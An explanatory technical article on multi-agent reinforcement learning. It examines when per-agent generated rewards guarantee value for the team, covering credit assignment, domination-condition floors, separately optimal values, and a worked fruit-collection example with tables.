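# When rewards generated for each agent guarantee value for the team in multi-agent reinforcement learning

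## What does it mean for generated rewards to serve the team?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment. In the cooperative case they form a team, like the robots in a warehouse or the traffic lights of a city, and the designers care about a single number, the team reward, which depends on what all the agents do together. Yet designers often generate a separate reward for each agent, using a formula, a learned network or a language model, and train each agent to maximise its own. This helps the team only if agents that do well by their own rewards also do well by the team's. That can be proved in some cases and is false in others, depending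 largely on what "do well" means.

### Rewards, policies and values

The standard model of a task for one agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next, so the agent can ignore how it got there. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

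Rewards arrive over time, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later ones count for less. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step's delay and 0.81 after two. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives both this reading of γ and another, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the process stops after any given step.

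The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following that policy from that state onwards. Albrecht and colleagues use the example of a Mars rover returning to base, with discount factor γ = 0.95. If the rover takes the steep, direct slope, it has an even chance of arriving (reward 10) or falling and breaking (reward −10), so that policy has value 0. The long way round gives a small negative reward on each leg and carries some risk of getting stuck, but its value is about 4.1. Each value holds for a particular reward, starting state and policy, and most of the confusion about generated rewards comes from leaving one of these three unstated.

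With several agents, the next state depends on the joint action, which consists of the actions all agents take at once. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls the problem a team Markov game if every agent receives the same reward. The attainable total is the largest team value that any single joint policy can reach.

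### Why a shared reward makes learning slow

Giving every agent the team reward is the obvious way to train a team, but it leaves the problem of credit assignment, which is working out whose actions earned the reward. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, three robots collect apples, and a heavy apple needs robots of sufficient combined skill. All three try to collect at the same moment. Two lift an apple together, but the third fails because it is too weak to lift the one beside it. All three then receive +1, so learning reinforces the failed attempt along with the successful ones. An agent may also learn to do very little, because its teammates' work still earns it the reward. Du and colleagues report that this is usually called the lazy agent problem.

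How much harder it is to learn from the team reward alone can be worked out mathematically, at least in the worst case. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) considered about the simplest possible team problem. Each of n agents acts once, in a single state, choosing between a right action that contributes 1 and a wrong action that contributes 0. The team reward is the average contribution, and the learner sees only that reward.

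The proof counts how much a learner can possibly find out. An average of n zeros and ones can take only n + 1 different values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records of rewards. A learner without randomness chooses its final policy on the basis of that record, which leaves it at most (n + 1)ᵐ policies to end up with. If nature picks the right actions by coin flips, any one fixed policy gets about half the agents right, and the probability that it gets nearly all of them right shrinks exponentially in n. Unless m is large, then, the learner's whole stock of possible policies probably contains no good one. For a policy within 0.05 of the optimum, the calculation gives

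m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1),

which is linear in n apart from the logarithm, and a further step extends the result to learners that randomise. Bagnell and Ng illustrate it with a city of 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day, and speak of the order of 100,000 days. The formula itself, logarithm included, guarantees about 2,800 days. That is still more than seven years for a problem in which each light has to learn one binary fact.

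If each agent could see its own contribution, two trials would be enough, one with everyone playing the first action and one with everyone playing the second. For richer problems, with many states and steps, Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n. They make strong assumptions, namely that each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows who neighbours whom, and that exploration reaches every local situation often enough. The learner then estimates a model from the local data and solves it offline for the team's average reward, which may take a lot of computation. The local rewards here are real parts of the team reward, and the learner uses them as information, but it doesn't follow that each agent can simply maximise its own part.

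In one experiment on a ring of computers that crash at random, and crash more often next to a crashed neighbour, agents learning only from neighbourhood rewards needed about the same number of examples at every team size tried, up to more than 100. Agents learning from the global reward needed a number roughly proportional to the team's size. The local method was much faster, but it was not guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

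Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, still find a trade-off between global and local rewards. A global reward adds noise to learning that grows with the number of agents, while local rewards allow faster learning but can leave the agents badly coordinated. Their method keeps the team's total reward as the objective, but each agent's learning signal leaves out another agent's rewards until the first moment the agent's action could affect them. Their upper bounds on the samples needed fall by up to a factor of n when the agents hardly interact, but don't fall when every agent immediately affects every other.

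Some methods reduce the noise without changing the agents' goal. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) subtracts from the shared reward an estimate of what the team would have earned without a given agent. Because this estimate does not depend on that agent's action, subtracting it leaves the average direction of learning unchanged and, under a stated condition, lowers the variance. Faster learning does not always produce a better final team. In one test of *COSAC* (2026), another method of per-agent credit, five agents tried to keep a beam level while placing weights on it with some random jitter. The method scored higher than a shared-reward baseline over training as a whole (0.950 against 0.927) but finished marginally lower (0.977 against 0.980).

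Individual rewards can badly hurt a team's performance. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four language-model agents, each holding one private number, to produce the full sorted list. Teams succeeded 93% of the time when every agent received the team's reward. They succeeded 13% of the time when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, because sending a number helped only the other agents, and many agents eventually stopped sending theirs. In a second task, searching a maze where any agent could find the exit alone, teams did about equally well with either reward. To handle credit assignment under the shared reward, training compared eight teams' attempts at each problem and reinforced whatever the better teams had done. The experiments used four agents in training, two tasks and one training run per condition. Their results do not affect the worst-case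 bound for large teams, but they show that a plausible individual reward can teach agents to withhold information the team needs.

### Rewards that guide and rewards that judge

Liu, Singh and colleagues distinguish two uses of a reward, evaluation and guidance, in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*. The team reward determines which joint policy is better, while a generated reward guides one agent's learning or planning. Even a designer who knows the team reward perfectly may want different rewards for guidance, because agents have limited time to plan and cannot foresee exactly what their teammates will do, and because a team may need its members to take different roles. In one of the paper's test worlds, for instance, one agent should fetch food while the other repairs the shelter.

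Liu and colleagues define the best generated rewards as those that lead the actual agents, with all their limitations, to the highest expected team reward. If the designer's options include giving every agent the team reward, the best option must be at least as good as that. This follows from the definition, and as they point out, it doesn't mean that anyone can find better rewards easily, or at all. It also covers only the best option, so a designer still needs to know whether a particular set of generated rewards serves the team.

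### An apple, a lemon and four quantities

A small example illustrates the possible answers. Agent 1 is at position 0 on a line, an apple is at 2, a lemon is at 4 and agent 2 is at 5. Each agent can move one place per step and collects a fruit by reaching it. Each fruit gives the team a reward of 1, once, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward arrives on the step after the agent reaches the fruit, when the agent can already move on, so a fruit one step away is worth 0.9 and a fruit two steps away is worth 0.81. This setting simplifies a fruit-collecting task from *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Reward Attribution Decomposition* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), in which the reward also depends on which agent collects the fruit. The team does best if agent 1 takes the apple, two steps away, and agent 2 takes the lemon, one step away, so the attainable total is 0.81 + 0.90 = 1.71.

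Suppose the designer gives each agent a reward of 1 for every fruit it collects, and each agent calculates its expected value as though the other will collect nothing. Agent 1 expects the apple after two steps and the lemon after four, worth 0.81 + 0.656 = 1.466. Agent 2 expects the lemon after one step and the apple after three, worth 0.90 + 0.729 = 1.629. These are surrogate values, which are computed from generated rewards, and their sum of about 3.10 is higher than the team's true value. If the reward is 0.5 instead, the surrogate values halve and their sum of about 1.55 is lower than the true value.

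The agents behave identically in both cases, since halving all of an agent's rewards does not change its best route. Each agent collects the fruit nearer to it, and the team earns 1.71. A third arrangement changes the behaviour. Agent 1 receives the full reward for both fruits and agent 2 receives nothing, so we assume agent 2 stays where it is. Agent 1 then collects both fruits alone.

| What the designer promises | Sum of separately optimal values | Sum of surrogate values for what the agents actually do | True value of what they do | Attainable total |
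|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pay to both agents | 3.10 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Half pay to both agents | 1.55 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Full pay to agent 1, none to agent 2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.71 |

A separately optimal value is the most that one agent could obtain if everything, including the other agents' behaviour, were arranged to suit its reward alone. The figures 3.10 and 1.55 are sums of these values. The next column uses the same generated rewards but counts only what the agents receive when both act. The true value measures that same behaviour with the team reward. In the bottom row, the surrogate values exactly predict the team's true value, but that value is still lower than the team could achieve.

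Separately optimal values deserve particular suspicion because common algorithms produce them under an unstated assumption. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action, updates its estimates as if the next action will be the best one for the reward in question. When several parties share control, another party's preference may decide that action. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), in which rival moral theories steer one agent, uses the established term "illusion of control" for the resulting error. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise notes that value functions learned separately converge to "selfish" estimates, whose sum is an easy-to-compute but crude approximation of the joint value.

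The optimism can provide an upper bound on the team's value. If the agents' rewards add up to the team reward, no joint policy can earn more than the sum of the separately optimal values, since no agent's share can exceed its own maximum. *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki, 2015) builds on a related idea. It splits a large team problem into parts and assumes favourable influences from outside each part, which gives upper bounds for evaluating approximate solutions. But an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the team will earn any particular amount.

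### Three kinds of guarantee

One kind of assurance is a floor, a quantity computed from the generated rewards that provably never exceeds the true value. If someone had proved in advance that the half-pay calculation could not overstate the true value, its result of 1.55 would have assured the designer of at least that much. Such proofs usually need a limit on the total generated reward, called the domination condition. A floor can be valid but useless. If the team reward is never negative, for example, zero is a floor for every policy. A higher floor also doesn't always come with a higher true value. A change of policy could raise the floor from 1.0 to 1.2 while the true value drops from 1.7 to 1.5, and the floor would be correct both times.

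A bounded distance from the optimum compares the team's true value with the attainable total. The bound may be a difference ("at most 0.3 below") or a fraction ("at least half"). In the bottom row of the table, the agents fall short by 0.24 and reach about 86% of the attainable total, which satisfies both example bounds. Such a bound rules out very poor policies, which a floor may not do. To calculate how much reward it guarantees, though, the designer has to know something about the attainable total, which is often the hardest quantity to compute in a large problem.

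The remaining kind of guarantee concerns policies rather than values. The generated rewards can have the same set of best joint policies as the team reward even if every value computed from them is wrong. For example, giving every agent the team reward multiplied by a thousand would preserve the best joint policies, but the rewards would predict the team's value very poorly. The guarantee also covers only agents that find a best policy, and gives no bound when learning stops short of one.

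A weaker version preserves the Nash equilibria, the joint policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. With a shared reward, a best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but a poor one can be too. In the Stag Hunt, a standard two-player game that Albrecht and colleagues discuss, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose each hunter instead receives the team's total, which is 8 if both hunt the stag, 4 if both hunt hares, and 3 if they choose differently. When both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone, because the total would fall from 4 to 3. Generated rewards that preserve every equilibrium of this game also preserve this one, which yields half the attainable total.

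## When do generated rewards give a floor under the true total, and why must they be non-negative?

In the fruit example, half pay gave separately optimal values that summed to 1.55, below the 1.71 that the team earned. Two proofs help determine whether a designer can rely on such a number in advance. The first compares the generated rewards with the team reward under a given joint policy, and it gives a floor. The second compares the most each agent could obtain under its generated reward and under its true reward. It is also correct, but it implies much less about the team than one might expect.

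### A floor under a given joint policy

Write R for the team reward at some step, g₁, …, gₙ for the generated rewards of the n agents at the same step, and w₁, …, wₙ for fixed non-negative weights that the designer chooses. The domination condition requires that

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ ≤ R

in every state and for every joint action.

Now fix any joint policy π and let the agents follow it. At each step of each possible run, the weighted generated rewards add up to at most the team reward. Multiplying both sides by the discount γᵗ preserves the inequality, because γᵗ is never negative. Adding up the steps and averaging over the possible runs also preserves it. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the left-hand side then splits into one surrogate value per agent. If V(π) is the team's value and Gᵢ(π) is agent i's surrogate value,

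w₁G₁(π) + w₂G₂(π) + … + wₙGₙ(π) ≤ V(π).

This derivation is elementary and does not depend on the sign of the rewards. For example, generated rewards of −3 and −4 sum to −7, which is a valid floor under a team reward of −6. The proof does require both sides to use the same joint policy, starting state and discount factor, and the condition must hold in every state the policy can reach. Checking the condition only on recorded data does not establish it for policies that visit other states.

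The floor is the weighted sum of the surrogate values, and the unweighted sum can exceed the team's value. Suppose two agents each receive 1 whenever the team receives 1, and both weights are ½. The condition holds, since ½ + ½ = 1, but the unweighted surrogate values add up to twice the team's value. The unweighted sum is also a floor if every weight is at least 1 and no generated reward is negative, because removing the weights then cannot raise the sum. Zhang and colleagues impose the domination condition on the non-negative "perceived rewards" of their method, Collaborative Q-learning, and maximise the unweighted sum, so the size of the weights matters there.

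*Learning Multiple Coordinated Agents under Directed Acyclic Graph Constraints* (Jang, Klabjan and colleagues, 2023) gives a theorem of this kind for tasks that feed into one another without ever looping back, like the stations of a production line, with one agent per task. Only the final tasks earn rewards, and the team reward is the sum of those rewards. Each agent that contributes to a final task gets a fraction of the credit for it, and the fractions for that task add up to at most 1. An agent's generated reward (a "synthetic reward" in the paper) is the sum of its shares of the final tasks' rewards. Jang and colleagues prove that if the final tasks' rewards are never negative, the agents' values under these generated rewards add up to no more than the team's value under the same joint policy.

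When the generated rewards are summed over all agents, each final task contributes its reward multiplied by its total fraction. Because that fraction is at most 1, the contribution is at most the reward itself, as long as the reward isn't negative. This is the domination condition with every weight equal to 1. If two final tasks earn 10 and 4 and their fractions total 0.9 and 0.5, the agents receive 9 + 2 = 11 out of 14. If the second task earns −4 instead, the agents receive 9 − 2 = 7 while the team earns only 6, so the generated total is no longer a floor under the true total.

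Jang and colleagues describe their surrogate as a lower bound on the optimal value, and conclude that it's enough to train the agents in parallel, each for its own generated reward. The theorem supports the lower bound if a single joint policy maximises the summed surrogate values. The inequality holds for every joint policy, so the highest floor cannot exceed the attainable total. But the theorem doesn't justify training in parallel. Even when the generated rewards in the fruit example add up to exactly the team reward, the separately optimal values add up to 3.10.

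The floor is highest when the designer chooses fractions that add up to exactly 1. The summed surrogate value then equals the team's value, so maximising it jointly is the same as solving the original problem. Any advantage has to come from easier learning, which such a theorem does not cover.

The theorem also does not cover the training method that the paper proposes. In that method, a learned "reward generator and distributor" produces a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the average team reward per period in earlier episodes. If that average is 10 and the team earns 2 in the current period, an output of 0.5 produces a reward of 5, which is more than the team earned. The method did better than methods that ignore the order of the tasks in four test environments, including a scheduling problem from an Intel packaging and test factory. These results are evidence for the algorithm,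 but they don't show that the generated rewards give a floor under the true total during training. Such a gap between theory and practice is normal. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods commonly optimise surrogate values that do not follow from the model of the task. Its example is methods for the video game StarCraft II that force the team's value to rise with each agent's own value, although the true optimal value is not guaranteed to have that form.

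### Why separately optimal values say little about the team

For the other comparison, suppose that the team reward is a sum of true rewards, one per agent, and that each agent's generated reward is never higher than its true reward. Then each agent's separately optimal value under the generated reward is at most its separately optimal value under the true one. The policy that is best for the generated reward has at least as high a value under the true reward, because the true reward is at least as high at every step. The policy that is best for the true reward has a value at least as high as that. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves this as a lemma: optimal value is monotone in the reward, meaning that raising the reward anywhere can't lower the optimal value. Summed over agents, the optimal values under the generated rewards are therefore at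 most those under the true rewards, again whatever the signs of the rewards.

A team usually cannot earn the sum of its agents' separately optimal values. Suppose two agents each have a job worth 1, both jobs need the same tool, and there is only time for one job. Each agent's separately optimal value is 1, because the team could give that agent the tool. These values add up to 2, but the team can earn at most 1. Now give each agent a generated reward of 0.9 for finishing its job. The separately optimal surrogate values add up to 1.8, which is below 2, as monotonicity requires, but 80% above the most the team can earn.

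The same thing happens in less obvious cases because optimal value is subadditive: the optimal value for a sum of rewards is at most the sum of the optimal values for each reward. Turner gives a proof and credits the result to unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos. The team's best joint policy has to serve all the rewards at once, while each separately optimal value has a policy of its own. Together, monotonicity and subadditivity give

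sum of optimal surrogate values ≤ sum of separately optimal true values ≥ attainable total.

The two inequalities point in opposite directions, so they don't determine how the surrogate values compare with the attainable total. In the fruit example, a reward of 0.9 per fruit gives separately optimal values that sum to 2.79, which is below the 3.10 for the full reward but well above the attainable total of 1.71.

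Oliehoek and colleagues build their upper bounds on this overestimate. In one of their problems, agents stand between burning houses and each can fight the fire on its left or its right. The "locally optimal" value of a group of houses is the reward the team could get from those houses if every agent chose its policy to maximize it. The team's best policy may give up some of that reward for a larger gain elsewhere, so the locally optimal value is an upper bound on the group's reward under that policy. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* reports an earlier result by Russell and Zimdars that choosing actions by adding up such values, each Q-learned separately, does not lead to optimal behaviour, although splitting the reward has worked well in experiments.

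The summed values exceed the attainable total by the sum of what each agent gives up under the team's best joint policy. No agent can give up a negative amount, so the excess is zero only if a single joint policy is best for every agent's reward.

*Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs* (2026) gives conditions that ensure this for a team divided into subteams. Every combination of the subteams' actions must be possible, each subteam's next state must depend only on its own state and actions, and no reward may depend on two subteams together. A subteam's choice then affects only its own term in the total, so the best joint choice consists of each subteam's own best choice at every step. A shared constraint on actions, such as the single tool, breaks this argument. The fruit example breaks it too, because a fruit that one agent has collected is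 no longer there for the other.

Subtracting a large enough correction turns the ceiling into a floor, even where the values do not add up exactly. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks whose reward is a function of several other rewards with known optimal values. All the tasks share their states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. A team fits this description if we treat the joint action as a single choice. For a sum of rewards with non-negative weights, the sum of the optimal values with the same weights is a ceiling. The correction is the optimal value of another reinforcement learning task. For a plain sum, that task's reward measures how much the agents disagree about what to do in the next state. It is the most they could obtain there if each could pick the joint action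 that suited it best, minus the most they could obtain from one joint action, discounted by one step. When the tool is about to change hands, the disagreement is 2 − 1 = 1, and subtracting it from the ceiling of 2 leaves exactly the attainable total. However, computing the correction requires solving a task with as many states and joint actions as the original.

How the designer splits the reward also affects the excess. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, train a neural network to split one agent's reward into parts. In each state, the network gives every part a positive share of the reward, and the shares add up to 1, so the parts always sum to the original reward. Training favours splits in which the best policy for one part collects a lot of that part and little of the others. On a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner, a successful run with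 four parts gave each part one corner. Less successful runs put three or all four corners into a single part. Grimm and Singh also prove that, under certain conditions, the best split by their measure never divides a state's reward between two parts.

They dismiss two splits as uninteresting, one that gives every part an equal share of the reward everywhere and one that puts the whole reward in a single part. For these two splits, though, the separately optimal values add up to exactly the attainable total. With equal shares, each of the n parts has 1/n of the optimal value. With the split they are looking for, which gives each part one corner, the sum exceeds the attainable total because a single agent cannot be in four corners at once.

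Their notion of independence also differs from the one a team needs. They call two rewards independently obtainable if pursuing one does not collect the other. The two jobs that need the same tool pass this test, since the agent doing one job earns nothing from the other. For a team, it matters more whether pursuing one reward prevents another agent from obtaining the other.

### Where negative rewards break a floor

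The domination argument and monotonicity hold for rewards of any sign, but the sign matters when a designer shortens the calculation, for instance by leaving out an agent or a source of reward. Suppose agent 1's true reward is 5 and agent 2's is −10, so the team's total is −5. Dropping agent 2 gives a surrogate of 5, which is above the true total and so is not a floor. If no reward can be negative, leaving rewards out cannot raise the total, so what remains is a valid floor.

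A planner that looks only H steps ahead also gives a floor under the true total if the later rewards it ignores cannot be negative. If the team reward can be as low as −m, the ignored steps can lower the true total by up to γᴴm/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and m = 1, this is about 1.2 when H = 20 and about 0.05 when H = 50. Discounting thus limits the loss from ignoring distant steps, and the designer can subtract this bound from the planner's total to restore the floor. Discounting does not limit the loss from ignoring an agent in the same way, because that agent's losses may begin immediately.

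Multiplying a non-negative reward by a weight between 0 and 1 is also safe, because it cannot increase the reward. It would increase a negative reward, since half of −10 is −5. The theorem by Jang and colleagues needs non-negative rewards at this step. Setting some of the generated rewards to zero is the same as giving them a weight of 0. This preserves the domination condition if the original rewards were non-negative, but removing a negative reward raises the sum and may push it above the team reward.

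Designers may also replace a sum by its largest term. If no agent's true reward is negative, the team reward is at least as large as any one agent's reward. By monotonicity, the attainable total is then at least as large as the largest separately optimal value. Adamczyk and colleagues list a similar bound for a task whose reward is the largest of several rewards. In the fruit example, agent 2's separately optimal value of 1.63 is a close floor under the attainable total of 1.71. The method fails with rewards of 5 and −10, because the largest term is 5 but the sum is −5.

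This also explains the figure for halved rewards. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the average of the separately optimal values is also a floor under the attainable total. With two agents, halving the rewards and adding up the values gives that average, 1.55. So the designer could have proved in advance that some joint policy would earn at least 1.55, using only the fact that no fruit has a negative value. With n agents, the designer would give each one 1/n of the full reward.

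That does not guarantee that the agents will follow such a policy. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each gets a reward of 1 for passing through. Each separately optimal value is 1, so their average is 1, and the team can earn that much if one robot waits. But if each robot plans as though the other will give way, they block each other and earn nothing. The fruit collectors can't block each other, and if both follow the routes they planned alone, a teammate can only cause the team to get a fruit sooner. So 1.55 is also a floor under what they actually earn.

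Some proofs assume non-negative rewards only for convenience. Grimm and Singh show that if two parts of the reward are different enough in value, the policies that are best for them must visit different states. Suppose one part's value is more than C higher under its own best policy than under the other part's. Then the total variation distance between the two policies' discounted state visits, which runs from 0 for identical visits to 1 for no overlap, is at least (1 − γ)C/(2R_max), where R_max is the highest reward. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and C = 8, the distance is at least 0.4. The proof uses the sign of the rewards only to ensure that no part exceeds R_max in absolute value, so replacing R_max with the largest absolute reward would make the result hold for negative rewards too. A floor under the true total does need non-negative rewards, because no change of constant would make 5 a floor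 under −5.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a large enough constant c to every reward makes them all non-negative. If the task goes on forever and rewards are discounted by a factor γ, this adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. With c = 10 and γ = 0.9, every value rises by 100, so the order of the policies stays the same. Turner uses the more general fact that multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which policies are best. Adding c also preserves the order if every episode lasts the same number of steps.

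A floor computed from the shifted rewards applies to the shifted total, so the designer has to subtract the constants at the end. Adding 10 to the rewards of 5 and −10 gives 15 and 0. Dropping agent 2 leaves 15, and subtracting 10 for each of the two agents gives −5, the true total. But if agent 2 receives −2 instead, the team earns 3 and the procedure still gives −5. The procedure in effect assumes that every ignored agent receives the lowest possible reward at every step. The floor is valid, but it may be too low to be useful, especially with many ignored agents or a discount factor close to 1.

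When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches an exit, where the episode ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. A direct route takes one step and has value −1. A detour takes three steps and has value −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, so the direct route is better. If the designer adds 2 to the reward at each step, the direct route has value 1 and the detour 2.71. The detour is now better because the agent receives the constant at more steps. The same problem arises when some agents can drop out before others, since the team then receives the constant more times by keeping them active.

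Treating the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever, and adding the constant at every step there too, fixes this. In practice, the agent can receive the discounted sum of those added rewards, 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, when it leaves. Discounted to the start, that adds 18 to the direct route and 14.58 to the detour. Their values become 19 and 17.29, each exactly 20 above the original, so the direct route is best again.

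### How much can a team lose by maximising a floor?

Choosing the joint policy that maximises a floor can fail completely, even when the floor is valid. If the team reward is never negative, zero is a valid floor under every joint policy, so every joint policy maximises it, including the worst one.

What matters is how close the floor comes to the truth at the team's best policy. Let L(π) be a floor under V(π) for every joint policy π. Let π* be a joint policy that maximises the true value and π′ one that maximises the floor. Then

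V(π*) − V(π′) ≤ V(π*) − L(π′) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*).

The first inequality holds because L(π′) is at most V(π′), and the second because π′ maximises L, so L(π′) is at least L(π*). The loss from maximising the floor is therefore at most the gap between the floor and the true total at the truly optimal policy, π*. This bound holds even if the floor is far too low for every other policy. If the agents' policy falls short of the highest floor by some amount, the bound grows by that amount.

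This is a special case of a theorem in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020). The paper is about choosing a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, but the theorem applies to maximising any proxy for a true objective. It bounds the loss by the sum of two terms. The first is small if the proxy scores at least one good option highly. The second is the largest amount by which the proxy overestimates any option. Underestimating poor options therefore does no harm, but a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. A floor never overestimates, so the second term is at most zero.

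That second term can be negative, which makes the general theorem sharper than the bound above. Suppose the only two joint policies are the earlier pair, where the floor rises from 1.0 to 1.2 while the true value drops from 1.7 to 1.5. Maximising the floor then loses 0.2. The gap at the optimal policy is 0.7, so the simple bound is correct but loose. The theorem by Buckman and colleagues subtracts the highest floor and the smallest gap under any policy from the attainable total, giving 1.7 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.2. A floor that is too low by the same amount for every policy therefore causes no loss.

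All the arrangements in the fruit example satisfy the domination condition with weights of 1. The table shows the result when the two agents jointly maximise the sum of their surrogate values.

| Reward for each fruit an agent collects | Highest floor | Floor at the team's best policy | Gap at the team's best policy | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pay to both agents | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
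| Half pay to both agents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Full pay to agent 1, none to agent 2 | 1.47 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| No pay to either agent | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | Up to 1.71 |

Halving the rewards leaves a large gap but causes no loss, because the floor is half the true value and the same joint policies maximise both. When only agent 1 is rewarded, the highest floor requires agent 2 to leave the lemon for agent 1 to collect later, even though the lemon is one step away from agent 2. The simple bound allows a loss of 0.90, while the sharper one allows 1.71 − 1.47 = 0.24. The team loses exactly 0.24, because the floor equals the true value whenever agent 2 stays where it is.

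A floor is more useful if it equals the true value at the agents' current policy. Any policy with a higher floor than the current one must then also have a higher true value. *A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning* (Vaswani, Bachem and colleagues, 2022) uses this to guarantee that updates to a single agent's policy never lower its true value. The zero floor equals the true value only if the current policy earns nothing.

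All these bounds assume that the agents maximise the floor jointly. Agents that train separately, each on its own generated reward, may fall far short of the joint maximum. In the doorway example, the two robots' rewards add up to exactly the team reward, so the gap is zero for every joint policy, and any joint policy that maximises the floor is optimal for the team. But if each robot plans as though the other will give way, they earn no reward.

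## What does the reward-assignment theorem of Collaborative Q-learning prove?

A designer can use a floor to see what a given set of generated rewards guarantees, but must still decide how to divide the team reward among the agents. Zhang and colleagues treat this division as an optimisation problem. They prove that an agent can find its own nearly optimal share by considering only nearby teammates, which would let agents act without a central controller and join new teams without retraining. However, the share is nearly optimal for a sum of surrogate values, and extending the result to the team's actual return requires further assumptions.

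### Dividing the reward

In this framework, each of K agents has its own actions and its own state sᵢ, such as its position. Each also has a perceived reward rᵢ, the paper's name for a generated reward, which is a table with one non-negative number for every state-action pair. The agent acts as if it were alone in the environment and this table were its reward, so its value Vᵢ(sᵢ; rᵢ) is a separately optimal value. Teammates influence the agent only through the table, which may change whenever any of them moves.

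The best tables are those that maximise

J(r₁, …, r_K) = V₁(s₁; r₁) + … + V_K(s_K; r_K)

while satisfying the domination condition, w₁r₁ + … + w_Kr_K ≤ r_e, for every state and action. Here r_e is the external reward, which the environment pays, and the weights wᵢ express the agents' preferences. Zhang and colleagues add the condition to keep J finite, since otherwise the designer could promise every agent an unlimited reward. They allow weights of zero, but an agent with zero weight could still receive an unlimited reward, so the weights have to be positive.

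In the fruit example, with weights of 1, giving the apple to agent 1 and the lemon to agent 2 makes J equal to 0.81 + 0.90 = 1.71. If each agent gets half of each fruit, J is only 1.55. This happens because Vᵢ is a convex function of the reward table, which means the value of the average of two tables is at most the average of their values. Convexity follows from subadditivity, since halving a table halves its value.

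Splitting each fruit's reward equally between the two agents is the average of two assignments, one that gives each agent the reward for the nearer fruit and another that gives it the reward for the farther one. These have J = 1.71 and J = 1.39, so the J of the equal split is at most their average, 1.55, and here equals it. The same argument applies to any other way of sharing a reward. So there is always a best assignment that gives each reward entirely to one agent, although sharing can be equally good, for instance when two agents are the same distance from a single fruit.

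The number of such assignments to compare grows quickly, from 3⁵ = 243 for three agents and five rewards to 10²⁰ for ten agents and twenty rewards. A central planner would also have to know every agent's state and solve the problem again at each step. Zhang and colleagues want to avoid this central computation, and their theorem is meant to show that agents lose little by ignoring what is far away.

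### How much can a distant reward matter?

The proof starts with a bound on how much an agent's optimal value changes when its reward table does. Lemma 2 says that for any two tables r and r′,

|Vᵢ(sᵢ; r) − Vᵢ(sᵢ; r′)| ≤ Σ γ^|sᵢ − x| · |r(x, a) − r′(x, a)|.

The sum covers all states x and actions a, and |sᵢ − x| is the number of steps the agent needs to reach x from its current state. With γ = 0.9, for example, adding 1 to a reward ten steps away raises the agent's value by at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

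To prove this, Zhang and colleagues change one entry of the table at a time. At the state where the reward changes, the agent's value changes by no more than the reward does, because changing the value of one option can't change the highest value among the options by more than that amount. Each step back towards the agent's current state multiplies the change by at most γ. Adding up the changes for all entries gives the lemma.

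The argument assumes that a changed reward stops mattering once the agent has passed the step where it could collect that reward. This assumption fails if the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. Suppose an agent stands on a charging pad, and the reward for each step there is raised from 0 to 1. If the task lasts two steps, the agent's value rises from 0 to 1.9, but the lemma allows a change of only 1. If the task goes on forever, the value rises to 10.

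The lemma does hold for rewards that disappear on collection, like the fruits, because under any policy the agent collects each reward at most once, and no earlier than the distance allows. For rewards that the agent can collect at every step, dividing the right-hand side by 1 − γ gives a correct bound. Treating the same place at different times as different states also repairs the lemma, but each lasting reward then counts as many rewards.

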